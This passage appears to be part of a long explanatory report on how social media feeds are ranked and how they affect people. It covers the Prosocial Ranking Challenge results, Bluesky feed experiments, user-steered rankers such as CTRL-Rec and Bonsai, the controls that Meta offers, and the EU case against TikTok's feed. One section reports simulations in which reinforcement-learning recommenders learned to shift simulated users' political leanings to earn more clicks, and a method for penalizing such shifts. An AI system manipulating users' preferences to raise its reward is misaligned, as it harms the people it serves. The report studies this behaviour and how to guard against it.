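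Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40, a reduction of less than 4%. Affective polarization in the United States has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so Stray and colleagues compare the change to undoing two and a half years of that growth.

Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by about the same amount. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. The index counts both as improvements, though a party's supporters may not see liking their own side less as a benefit.

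The table shows the results for each ranker. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on Reddit | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
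| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

Estimated polarization was lower with all five rankers, but only two of the reductions are statistically significant. Promoting constructive posts seems to have worked better when the ranker also demoted hostile ones, though the difference between the two Perspective rankers could be due to chance.

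Researchers measured reported experience by asking participants about their previous two weeks on each site. They asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something "bad for the world", a phrase from Facebook's own survey. Answers got slightly worse overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Bad news or posts contradicting participants' views may have upset them. Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that participants may have valued. The researchers write in their Prosocial Ranking Challenge post that they had no real chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first.

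Add News reduced polarization the most but had the worst effect on people's experience. A platform that optimised for satisfaction surveys, as Kuaishou does, might well have rejected it.

Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, so one or two could easily look significant by chance. The drop in polarization is 2.25 times its standard error, while the drop in reported experience is more than three times its own. The evidence that the rankers made people's experience slightly worse is therefore somewhat firmer than the evidence that they reduced polarization. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Even Add News didn't improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

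The main reason to take the polarization result seriously is that it agrees with earlier work. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of 2.1 points, and the change was 0.96 points in an experiment where people subscribed to news outlets from the other side. Other methods, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, reduce the gap by 5.4 points on average, but most are one-time events whose effects fade, whereas a ranker can run every day for every user.

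### How far engagement held up

The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", but whether that is true depends on the platform. In the browser the researchers could observe, participants spent an average of about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the published changes amount to losses of roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a gain of roughly 11% on X. Kuaishou reported a 0.4% rise in app time as a success, so Meta is unlikely to regard a 7% loss as small.

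Time on the three sites combined fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which is not significant at the 5% level. That result would reassure a company that owned all three, but Facebook doesn't benefit from extra time on X. Some of that extra time may have come from Facebook, since the extension changed all three feeds at once. An experiment that changed one site at a time could show whether people moved between sites.

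The published averages for time also seem to come from only two of the five rankers. On every platform, the averages match the combined result for the two Perspective rankers to within 0.001 minutes a day. The statistical model compares people who were at the same stage of the experiment on the same date, and the other three rankers, which started about a month later, probably had no control participants at their stage. A plain average of the five rankers' estimates gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes a day on X, and losses of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

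Diverse Approval accounts for much of the difference. It cut time on X by 0.51 minutes a day, or about 17%, even though GPT-4o Mini chose its posts partly for how engaging they were. A particular X user is not much like the average Republican or the average Democrat, and everyone's new posts came from the same pool.

The researchers say in their Prosocial Ranking Challenge post that they don't know the reason for the rise on X under the other four rankers. They conclude from it that X's ranker was not making the best possible trade-off between the company's interests and society's, since another order improved both. This is a fair inference for the ranker that demoted toxic posts, which lowered polarization, raised time on X by about 16% and had no significant effect on reported experience. But the result doesn't show that X would gain as much by adopting that ranker, because the experiment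 covered only the browser.

At least 30% of participants' social media use had to be on a desktop computer, but their phones still showed the normal feeds. The researchers argue that effects on polarization would be larger if a ranker ran on phones too. By the same reasoning, the drop in time spent on Facebook would also be larger. Phones also complicate measurement, because someone who switched from a phone to a computer would appear to be spending more time on X.

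Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. People left the control and treated groups at similar rates, so dropouts probably did not bias the comparison much. But they made an already unusual sample less typical. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the researchers had contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit the sample.

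The experiment lasted six months, but participants had used the new feeds for only three to four months by the last survey. Stray and colleagues consider that long enough, because users usually adjust to a ranking change in about three months. Facebook's test of removing quality terms suggests more caution, since its effect on activity reversed between one month and two years.

X also matters to the result on polarization. Among people who had not used X during the baseline period, the index fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which could be chance. Because this sample was smaller, the rankers may still have reduced polarization on Facebook and Reddit, but the evidence that they did is fairly weak.

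### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers who use an extension depend on the posts that the platform's own ranker supplies. Bluesky, a network similar to X, lets outsiders build complete feeds from all public posts. Brady and ten co-authors used this access for the experiment in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). *Nature* published it as a registered report, which means that referees reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. This makes it harder to select the most flattering result afterwards.

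For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used one of three feeds. The first was chronological. The second favoured posts similar to those the participant had engaged with before and posts that were popular with other users. The third, called "diversified extremity", started from the second and re-ranked its political posts. It lowered political posts by "superposters", who post more than five times in a day, and those that Perspective API rated as toxic. It raised those that the API rated as constructive.

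According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement feed contained about 37% more political content and moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election, and almost 80% more after it. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. In an earlier simulation, toxic posts made up 2.9% of all English-language posts, 4.3% of those in the engagement feed and 2.8% of those in the diversified feed.

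The reduction in toxicity follows partly from the rankers' design, because Perspective API scores the content of each post. Brady told Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that the team was not making a "top-down decision about content itself", which is true of the rule about superposters but not of the use of Perspective API. One referee remarked that measuring such content in the feeds was almost a check that the rankers worked. The effects on the people who read the feeds are more useful to know.

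After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed, and they logged in about as often. This supports Brady's view that the trade-off between civility and engagement "may be overstated", but logins are weak evidence here. The original plan required participants to log in at least twice a day and to like, share or write something at least once. A referee objected that people could log in, like the first post and leave. If the rule stayed in force, the three groups may have logged in about equally often only because they were following it. The referees also asked for data on time spent and content viewed, and Brady's team responded with the login counts and with figures on which kinds of post people engaged with.

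People who used the engagement feed thought that others in their network disliked the other party more. They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Brady suggests that readers saw toxic posts attract angry replies and concluded that most people disapproved. Participants did not become more likely to engage with toxic or moralizing posts themselves.

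Some effects may have been too small for this experiment to find. One referee pointed out that the plan could reliably detect effects of 0.10 standard deviations, while comparable experiments with far more people had found effects of about 0.03 to 0.06. The reduction in polarization across the five rankers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was even smaller. Bluesky's users also lean left, and Brady's team built the engagement feed themselves, so the rankers at X or Meta may not have the same faults.

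### What posters would do

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small fraction of a platform's users, so people who write posts had no reason to write differently. If 3 of an author's 100,000 readers are in an experiment that hides half of all hostile posts, the author loses one or two views per hostile post and doesn't notice. If the platform used the same ranker for everybody, the author would lose 50,000 views and might well try another style.

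Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this is a serious gap in the evidence. When a ranker shows some messages to more people, users learn what spreads and adjust what they post. This gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone, including people who use a chronological feed. Users whose ranking is switched off in an experiment therefore still read posts that were influenced by the ranker. This would explain how Meta's experiments could find no effect on attitudes even if engagement ranking had made political debate worse.

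Some evidence suggests that posters do adapt. One Polish party estimated that its posts became more negative after Facebook changed its formula. But experiments on individual readers can't test whether posters adapt, so people who believe feeds are harmful could use this argument to dismiss any contrary result. Testing it would require changing the ranking for a whole platform, or for a whole community whose members mostly read one another's posts.

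Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to become more effective as journalists and politicians respond by adopting a more constructive tone to reach their audience. People who are less polarized also tend to share less polarizing material, which would improve their friends' feeds.

Posters could also learn to get high scores from the classifiers without becoming more constructive. The Perspective rankers originally included a score for nuance, until the team found that it mostly measured the length of a comment. The mistake was harmless in an experiment, but on a live platform it would have rewarded people for padding their posts. The remaining classifiers don't check whether a post is true, so a polite personal story could score well even if it were false. A platform would have to keep retraining the classifiers on new human judgments as posters adapted.

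Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps. People could choose its feeds for everyday use on phones and computers, so it could show whether readers stay with a prosocial feed when nobody pays them to. Posters would have a reason to change what they post only if a large share of their readers chose such a feed.

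## Feeds that users steer in their own words

Unlike the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Milli and colleagues' re-ranking of Twitter used what participants said they wanted to see, but participants had to rate every tweet. A written request takes far less work, because one sentence, such as "less celebrity gossip and more local history", can apply to thousands of posts the user has never seen. Language models make this practical because they can classify each post by whether it fits the request.

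### From a sentence to a ranking score

In *CTRL-Rec*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe a way to add written requests to an ordinary recommender. Three of the team, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Smitha Milli, had also worked on the Twitter study. CTRL-Rec keeps the platform's usual ranking score and adds one term:

score = usual score + control weight × predicted fit with the request

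The predicted fit is an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with an item, given what they wrote. A request can be a passing wish or a standing rule, such as "Never recommend me war movies". The platform sets the control weight, though it could let users adjust it.

The simplest way to measure fit is to have a language model rate every item against every request. On a platform with a billion items, each new request would take a billion ratings. The researchers instead had a language model rate a sample of items and trained a model that needs less computation to predict those ratings. They used MovieLens, a public dataset with about 32 million ratings of 87,000 films. Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up requests, and Llama 3.1 70B rated how well randomly chosen films matched them, which produced 220,000 training examples.

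Llama rated each match from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model assigned to each. If Llama assigns a 10% probability to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the film scores 4.2. This separates films that would all have scored 4 if the researchers had used only Llama's single answer.

The cheaper model turns the request into one list of numbers and each film into another. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that each list has only two numbers, standing roughly for humour and violence:

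| | Humour | Violence | Fit with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a gentle comedy | 0.8 | −0.4 | |
| Gentle comedy | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80 |
| Violent comedy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.56 − 0.36 = 0.20 |

A film's numbers don't depend on the request, so the platform can calculate them in advance. A new request then needs only one run of the model and some multiplication. For ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this method is at least 100 million times more efficient than querying the language model directly.

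Because the method takes so little compute, it can also influence which candidates the recommender fetches. Someone who asks for Polish films can get them even if their viewing history would never have brought one up.

Adding the two scores directly worked less well than ranking all the films twice, once by predicted engagement and once by fit, and blending the two positions. In the user study, fit had a weight of 0.995. If engagement had the remaining 0.005, one place in the fit ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Lower totals rank higher, so a film in 10th place for fit and 5,000th for engagement (9.95 + 25 = 34.95) would rank above a film in 40th place for fit and 100th for engagement (39.8 + 0.5 = 40.3). Engagement would mostly affect the order of films that fit the request about equally well.

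CTRL-Rec fine-tunes only the model that predicts how well an item fits a user's request, using training labels from a language model instead of people. The engagement model is unchanged. A request only raises or lowers items in the ranking, so a user who writes "never" may still see unwanted items unless the platform adds a filter.

### Tests with simulated and real film fans

Carroll and colleagues first tested how much requests could change a feed. They picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make one user's top ten films resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Adding requests that Gemini wrote and revised over up to three rounds closed about 30% to 45% of the remaining gap. Gemini could see the target list while it wrote, and the researchers kept its best attempt. Real users rarely know exactly which ten films they want, so the result is closer to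 an upper limit than to a forecast.

The user study had 19 participants, all of whom used the film-rating site Letterboxd, with an average age of 27. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the filters plus written requests. The first four measures below are answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the last two are shares of the recommended films.

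| | With written requests | Filters only | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was easy to control my recommendations" | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Could express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Needed a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% | No |
| Films marked "Watched" | 5% | 15% | Yes |

The clearest gain was in how well people could express what they wanted. The gains in control and satisfaction only just reached statistical significance, and participants knew which version they were using, which may have raised their ratings of the new one. They were also shown fewer films they had already seen, which is harder to attribute to politeness. One participant said the requests led to "weird things I haven't seen but interest me".

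The paper concludes that CTRL-Rec did not reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a sizeable change in either direction. The study also measured engagement by whether people pressed a button marked "Interested", which is weak evidence of whether they would watch the films or come back the next week. It didn't measure unwanted content, and a film catalogue contains little of the abuse and misinformation found on social media. Most of the films are also well known enough for a language model to have seen them in training, which makes them an easier test than newly written posts.

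### Weighting values and describing a whole feed

Some people find it easier to choose from a list than to write a request. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offer users of X a list of 78 values, such as "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Equality". The team started with 145 values from six academic frameworks. They dropped those that nobody could judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that usually occurred together.

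Users give each value they care about a weight between −1 and 1. A browser extension collects about 70 posts from the user's feed, and GPT-4o mini labels each post 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen. The extension multiplies each label by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Suppose someone gives "Cheerful" a weight of 0.5 and "Offensive Content" a weight of −0.4. A strongly cheerful, friendly joke scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A cruel joke that is both strongly cheerful and strongly offensive scores 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The cruel joke ranks below the friendly one but above every post that is neither cheerful nor offensive, which the user may not have expected.

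In a ten-minute test with 257 people, 44 used the full list and the others each used one of the six original frameworks. Those with the full list raised "Cheerful" most (an average weight of 0.47), followed by "Usefulness", and lowered "Spam, Reposts, Bots" (−0.33). In separate interviews, 10 of 12 people preferred the full list to a single framework.

People's choices also depended on which values were listed. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people with a short list and only 0.07 among people with the full one. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options replaced it with more specific values, such as "Broadminded" or "Tolerance". People may also have divided their attention among more values. Either way, the company that chooses the list influences the preferences it collects.

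*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for building feeds on Bluesky. The tool gives users more control than Alexandria but requires more work from them. The user writes what the feed is for, and GPT-4o suggests sources and a list of things to include or limit, all of which the user can edit. GPT-4o then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the list. Bonsai filters out posts that score 0 and re-ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user picks. It does not use the user's own clicks and likes.

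Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. In 15 of these, they asked to remove or reduce something, such as "outrage-farming content" or politics. Annotators checked a sample of posts from 14 feeds and judged 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant, and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded. Several participants were glad that they could like or reply to a post without causing the feed to show them more like it.

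Participants disagreed about whether the work was worth it. Four put in a lot of effort and thought the result justified it, and five were content with their first attempt. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either gave it up or built another. One liked how the feed filtered political posts but complained that it didn't learn from behaviour: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". CTRL-Rec would suit that person better, because it uses predictions from behaviour to cover what a request leaves out.

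### What the large platforms offer

Meta has gone furthest among the large companies. On 10 December 2025 Instagram launched "Your Algorithm", which shows people the topics it thinks they like in Reels, its short-video feed, and lets them type in others. Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reported the launch in the United States. A month later Instagram extended it to everyone who uses the app in English. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that people can enter things they want to see less of in a separate field, but can't use it to ask for fewer ads.

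The control reached Instagram's main feed in June 2026. It lets users choose topics, but Instagram still decides how much of the feed comes from strangers. Users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) noted in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, though that is apparently what many of them want most. When Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, showed new ways to reach the control later that month, the most popular comments asked for this, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Instagram тестує більше способів налаштування функцій користувацького алгоритму*. Hutchinson (2026) also found, in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, that the new features left some of users' biggest requests unanswered.

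Threads, Meta's rival to X, accepts requests in full sentences. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes a public post beginning "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, which changes their feed for three days. Others can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. The feature started in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Making requests public helps them spread, but it will discourage the people with the most personal reasons for asking. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may not want to announce that they need fewer dieting posts. Meta's *User Control*, a guide to its settings, also lists custom feeds on Threads, which people can build around topics or accounts. At X, Elon Musk has promised that users will be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok.

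Meta announced Dear Algo without giving usage figures, and there is little reason to expect high use. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use existing controls, such as "See less often" buttons, and that the buttons often don't work when people do use them. TikTok's "not interested" button is one such control. Hardly anyone turned on Meta's option to hide like counts. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to a control that few people use but leaves the default feed unchanged. To rule this out, a platform would have to publish how many people use a control and how much it changes their feeds.

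Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer these controls to letting users turn the algorithm off. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports Mosseri's claim that engagement can halve on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. He made the claim while Australia was consulting on making platforms offer such a feed. In Meta's 2020 experiment, a mostly chronological feed reduced time on Instagram by only 10%. The two figures could both be right, since time and engagement are different measures and Instagram has changed since 2020, but Mosseri had an interest in quoting the larger one.

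### Whose judgment the feed should follow

A platform that demotes posts because raters find them harmful overrules users who know what the posts contain and want them anyway. The best argument for doing so is that some posts harm other people, such as the person a hateful post attacks, and a reader can't accept that harm on their behalf. When a post could harm only the reader, the argument is much weaker and depends on showing that the reader isn't choosing freely, as when someone with an eating disorder wants dieting videos.

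A feed that follows behaviour can also go against what people want, though they are less likely to notice. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an impulsive self keeps scrolling after the reflective self has had enough. What people click also depends partly on how the feed ranks posts. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would choose it by about 40%. If 30% of people would choose a post at the top, about 20% would choose it lower down. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason, and it didn't change how relevant or trustworthy they found the posts. Unless its designers correct for position, a recommender that treats each click as a preference will count some of the effect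 of its own ranking as the user's taste.

Behaviour still reveals preferences that people struggle to put into words. A Bonsai user who wanted a feed to match their sense of humour found it "pretty hard to do". Others were happy with feeds that learned from their clicks, and one felt that they had a really good Twitter feed because they exercised self-control over what they clicked on. For these people, written requests would be useful for correcting a click-based feed but would not replace it well.

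One risk of user control is that people can use it to seek out hostile or one-sided material. Many participants in the Twitter study wanted to see attacks on their political opponents. One Bonsai user asked for trustworthy and neutral sources, then added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Kolluri and colleagues warn of a "values-based filter bubble", since people's values are related to their politics. They add that engagement ranking already creates bubbles and gives people no way out. A written control lets people ask for respectful posts they disagree with.

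The evidence on what people would request is encouraging but limited. On average, Alexandria's users asked for cheerful and useful posts, and Bonsai's users mainly asked for topics that interested them. However, a minority may want the opposite, and a group of academics on Bluesky is a poor guide to what users of X or Facebook would request.

A platform that gives users a control still has to decide how much the control can override. Suppose a hostile post has an engagement score of 0.6, a harm penalty of 0.5, and a score of 0.9 for how well it fits a user's request. A harmless post has an engagement score of 0.5, no penalty, and a fit score of 0.2.

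| Control weight | Hostile post | Harmless post |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 | 0.5 + 0.10 = 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.90 = 1.00 | 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70 |

When the request has a weight above about 0.57, it outweighs the demotion. A weight high enough to make the control useful may therefore let people undo the platform's protections. A platform could avoid this by filtering out the worst material for everybody and using requests to rank the rest. That is a reasonable compromise for abuse and threats, but the company still has to decide what counts as the worst.

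### Feeds that change what people want

A feed can also change people's preferences, which these arguments treat as something people bring to it. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranker altered people's political opinions and the accounts they followed. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period can learn to change people's preferences without anyone planning it, if the new preferences would make them engage more.

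Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing users' opinions to increase its reward. The recommender is rewarded for clicks, which depend partly on the user's opinions. It can therefore increase its reward by finding posts that suit the user or by using posts to shift the user's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans count a recommender as exploiting the second method if it recommends something it would not have recommended if posts had no effect on opinions.

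They tested the idea on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each session, the recommender made 30 recommendations, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two. In the simulation, seeing a post from the opposing side also made partisans more likely to click on posts from their own. This rule simplified a real finding that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

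The recommender has an incentive to show the left-wing user some right-wing posts first. Suppose each one multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.2 (an invented number), up to the simulation's limit of 75%. Thirty left-wing posts would get an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If the recommender starts with four right-wing posts, those get only 0.4 clicks on average, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the limit. The other 26 posts then get an average of 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9.

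The recommender found this strategy by trial and error. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on partisan users it had not seen in training. It showed the centrist user what they liked, since the rule gave it no way to polarize them.

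A much simpler recommender did about as well. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then showed only the one that had received the most clicks. The manipulation therefore brought little extra reward, yet training repeatedly produced it.

The simulation shows that an algorithm will exploit such an effect if one exists and increases its reward. It doesn't show that real feeds do this, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarizing rule themselves, and real people respond to far more than three news sources. The risk also depends on how training assigns rewards. OneRec's P-Score rewards each video for the predicted response to that video, so training does little to reinforce showing someone a video they dislike now to gain clicks later.

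One remedy is to reward the recommender for satisfying a fixed record of the user's preferences, which it can't influence. The record would soon go out of date, however. If someone became interested in politics because of a friend, the feed would go on treating them as uninterested. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a more flexible answer, three years before Carroll's work on CTRL-Rec. They train a model on past choices to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, so that a company can check before launch. They then add two terms to the training objective:

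objective = engagement now + ν₁ × value by the user's initial preferences + ν₂ × value by the user's "natural" preferences

The first added term measures how much the user would have valued the chosen items before the recommender influenced their tastes. The second allows for ordinary changes of taste. It uses the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random, which is a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The numbers ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two terms.

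The researchers tested this on simulated users, with "short-sighted" recommenders that optimized only for the next item and "long-term" ones that optimized for the whole sequence.

| | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with added terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
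| Long-term, with added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards items that they would originally have found worthless. The added terms largely prevented this, but they also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but few companies would agree. The short-sighted recommender did better on all three measures with the added terms than without them. The approach still worked when the researchers trained the long-term recommender on users simulated from past data, without direct access to the users' real preferences.

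As in the tampering study, the researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would benefit the recommender. The method also needs an accurate account of how preferences lead to choices, which no platform has for real people. It is cautious by design, so it penalizes good changes along with bad ones. For example, a feed that gradually led someone from celebrity news to science would look suspicious, because neither their initial preferences nor a random feed would have taken them there.

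Written requests make this problem harder to ignore, because some users want their preferences to change. CTRL-Rec's training data included requests for help learning to appreciate something new. If a user asks to learn to enjoy opera, a penalty based on their initial preferences would work against the request. A designer could treat the request as permission for that change and penalize other changes, but neither of Carroll's papers tests this combination.

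## The European case against TikTok's recommendation algorithm

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a notice accusing the company of breaching the Digital Services Act (DSA). This EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's preliminary view is that the feed can draw vulnerable people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and that tapping "not interested" on a video or refreshing the recommendations doesn't work for long. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action of this kind anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

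### Harm through repetition

The investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, which one official called the "least harmful" category. Their examples included "what I eat in a day" videos and SkinnyTok, a trend of videos about being thin. Officials said such videos can look harmless one at a time but harm a young or vulnerable person who sees hundreds of them. They stressed that they were not asking TikTok to remove anything.

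The Commission attributes the problem to TikTok's system treating repeated watching and liking as "positive signs of interest", according to its press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Someone who watches a weight-loss video because it makes them anxious about their body therefore gets more such videos, much as a Twitter user who argued with hostile posts could get more hostile posts. TikTok's surveys don't detect this build-up of similar videos because they cover only single videos.

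The Commission spent two and a half years developing its investigative tools. As Martin reports, it obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and psychologists, psychiatrists and design specialists helped it examine about 20,000 videos. One official said the team had enough information without access to the exact algorithm. The officials would not describe their tests, because a platform that knew them could adjust its feed to pass. TikTok can check and challenge the evidence, but other researchers can't repeat the tests.

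TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission alleges that the company did not analyse them properly or introduce adequate safeguards. This claim is narrower than saying the feed made particular people ill, and the Commission can try to prove it without measuring anyone's health.

### Why the controls wear off

TikTok tries to limit repetition by "dispersing" topics, or spreading similar videos out through the feed. The Commission considers this ineffective. It also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" option stops working after a while.

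Dispersion depends on how the software labels videos. Suppose a feed may contain no more than two videos with the same label in any ten. It could still show eight bleak videos out of ten without breaking that rule: two each about breakups, loneliness, insomnia and dieting.

A tap on "not interested" can lose its effect because the user keeps watching videos on the topic, which, unlike tapping, takes no decision. Suppose one tap lowers a topic's score by 10 points and each video watched to the end raises it by 1. If the feed still shows the user two videos on the topic each day and the user finishes both, the score is back where it started after five days.

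The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every system described so far, except tools such as Bonsai that ignore the user's clicks. It would also leave TikTok with very little data, since at Kuaishou fewer than one view in 10,000 produced a questionnaire answer. TikTok would probably have to predict what most users would say, as it already does with its surveys. But models make these predictions largely from behaviour, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept the predictions as explicit preferences.

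Explicit requests would not solve the whole problem either, since a person in low spirits may ask for sad songs and mean it.

### TikTok's reply and the possible fine

TikTok had not responded when Martin's article appeared in The Record. Three days later, Bot Mutiny reported that TikTok disputes the findings and attributed this to The Record, but Martin's article contains no such statement. Earlier in the investigation, in February 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that those findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform".

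The November findings are preliminary too. The law firm Slaughter and May, writing about February's findings, explains that TikTok can examine the investigation file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual global revenue. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes that revenue, but the maximum fine would be €600 million for every €10 billion.

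The case could also end in a settlement. In December 2025 the Commission closed the part of its investigation on advertising transparency after TikTok made binding commitments. A similar agreement on the recommender might change the feed sooner than a fine that TikTok contests in court. Officials said they were also looking at other platforms because these push users into rabbit holes in similar ways.

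### How outsiders test a feed

Researchers who can't inspect a recommender usually create new accounts, have software operate them in a planned way, and record what the feed shows. The Wall Street Journal did this in 2021 with more than 100 automated TikTok accounts. One account engaged with posts about depression, and within about 36 minutes 93% of what it received was about sad topics. Olivia Carville recalls the result in a Bloomberg Businessweek feature of 4 August 2026, which the blog post *The Headline Shook Me* reproduces. Such fast learning could help explain why a refresh helps only briefly.

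*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses reinforcement learning to work out how to steer the feed, which makes it more flexible than a fixed script. The software chooses how to interact with each video, for example by liking it, and earns a reward when TikTok serves more of the content the auditor is looking for. It learns which responses bring up a given kind of video, whereas Kuaishou trained OneRec to find videos that people respond to.

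The team checked how well the software recognised nine topics, then ran eight experiments to see whether it could push TikTok's feed towards particular topics and sentiments. Sentiment matters because two videos on the same topic can affect a viewer very differently. One video about depression may encourage people to seek help while another tells them there is no point, and an audit that counted only topics would treat them alike.

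An audit like this shows how bleak a feed can become, but not how many people get such a feed, because few users behave like a program that likes every bleak video. If only one person in a thousand did, a platform with 150 million users would still show such a feed to 150,000 people. To find the real number, an auditor needs viewing histories from actual users or data from the company.

Automated accounts are better suited to testing controls. To use invented numbers, an auditor could steer 40 accounts until 70% of their videos were sad, refresh half of the accounts, and then have all 40 behave identically. If sad videos fell to 10% on the refreshed accounts but were back at 65% two days later, the refresh would have worked only briefly. TikTok could fairly object that the result depends on what the accounts did after the refresh, since continuing to watch sad videos would bring them back.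 The Commission could answer that a person who has asked for a different feed may still stop at a familiar kind of video, and that the request should count for more than the viewing.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

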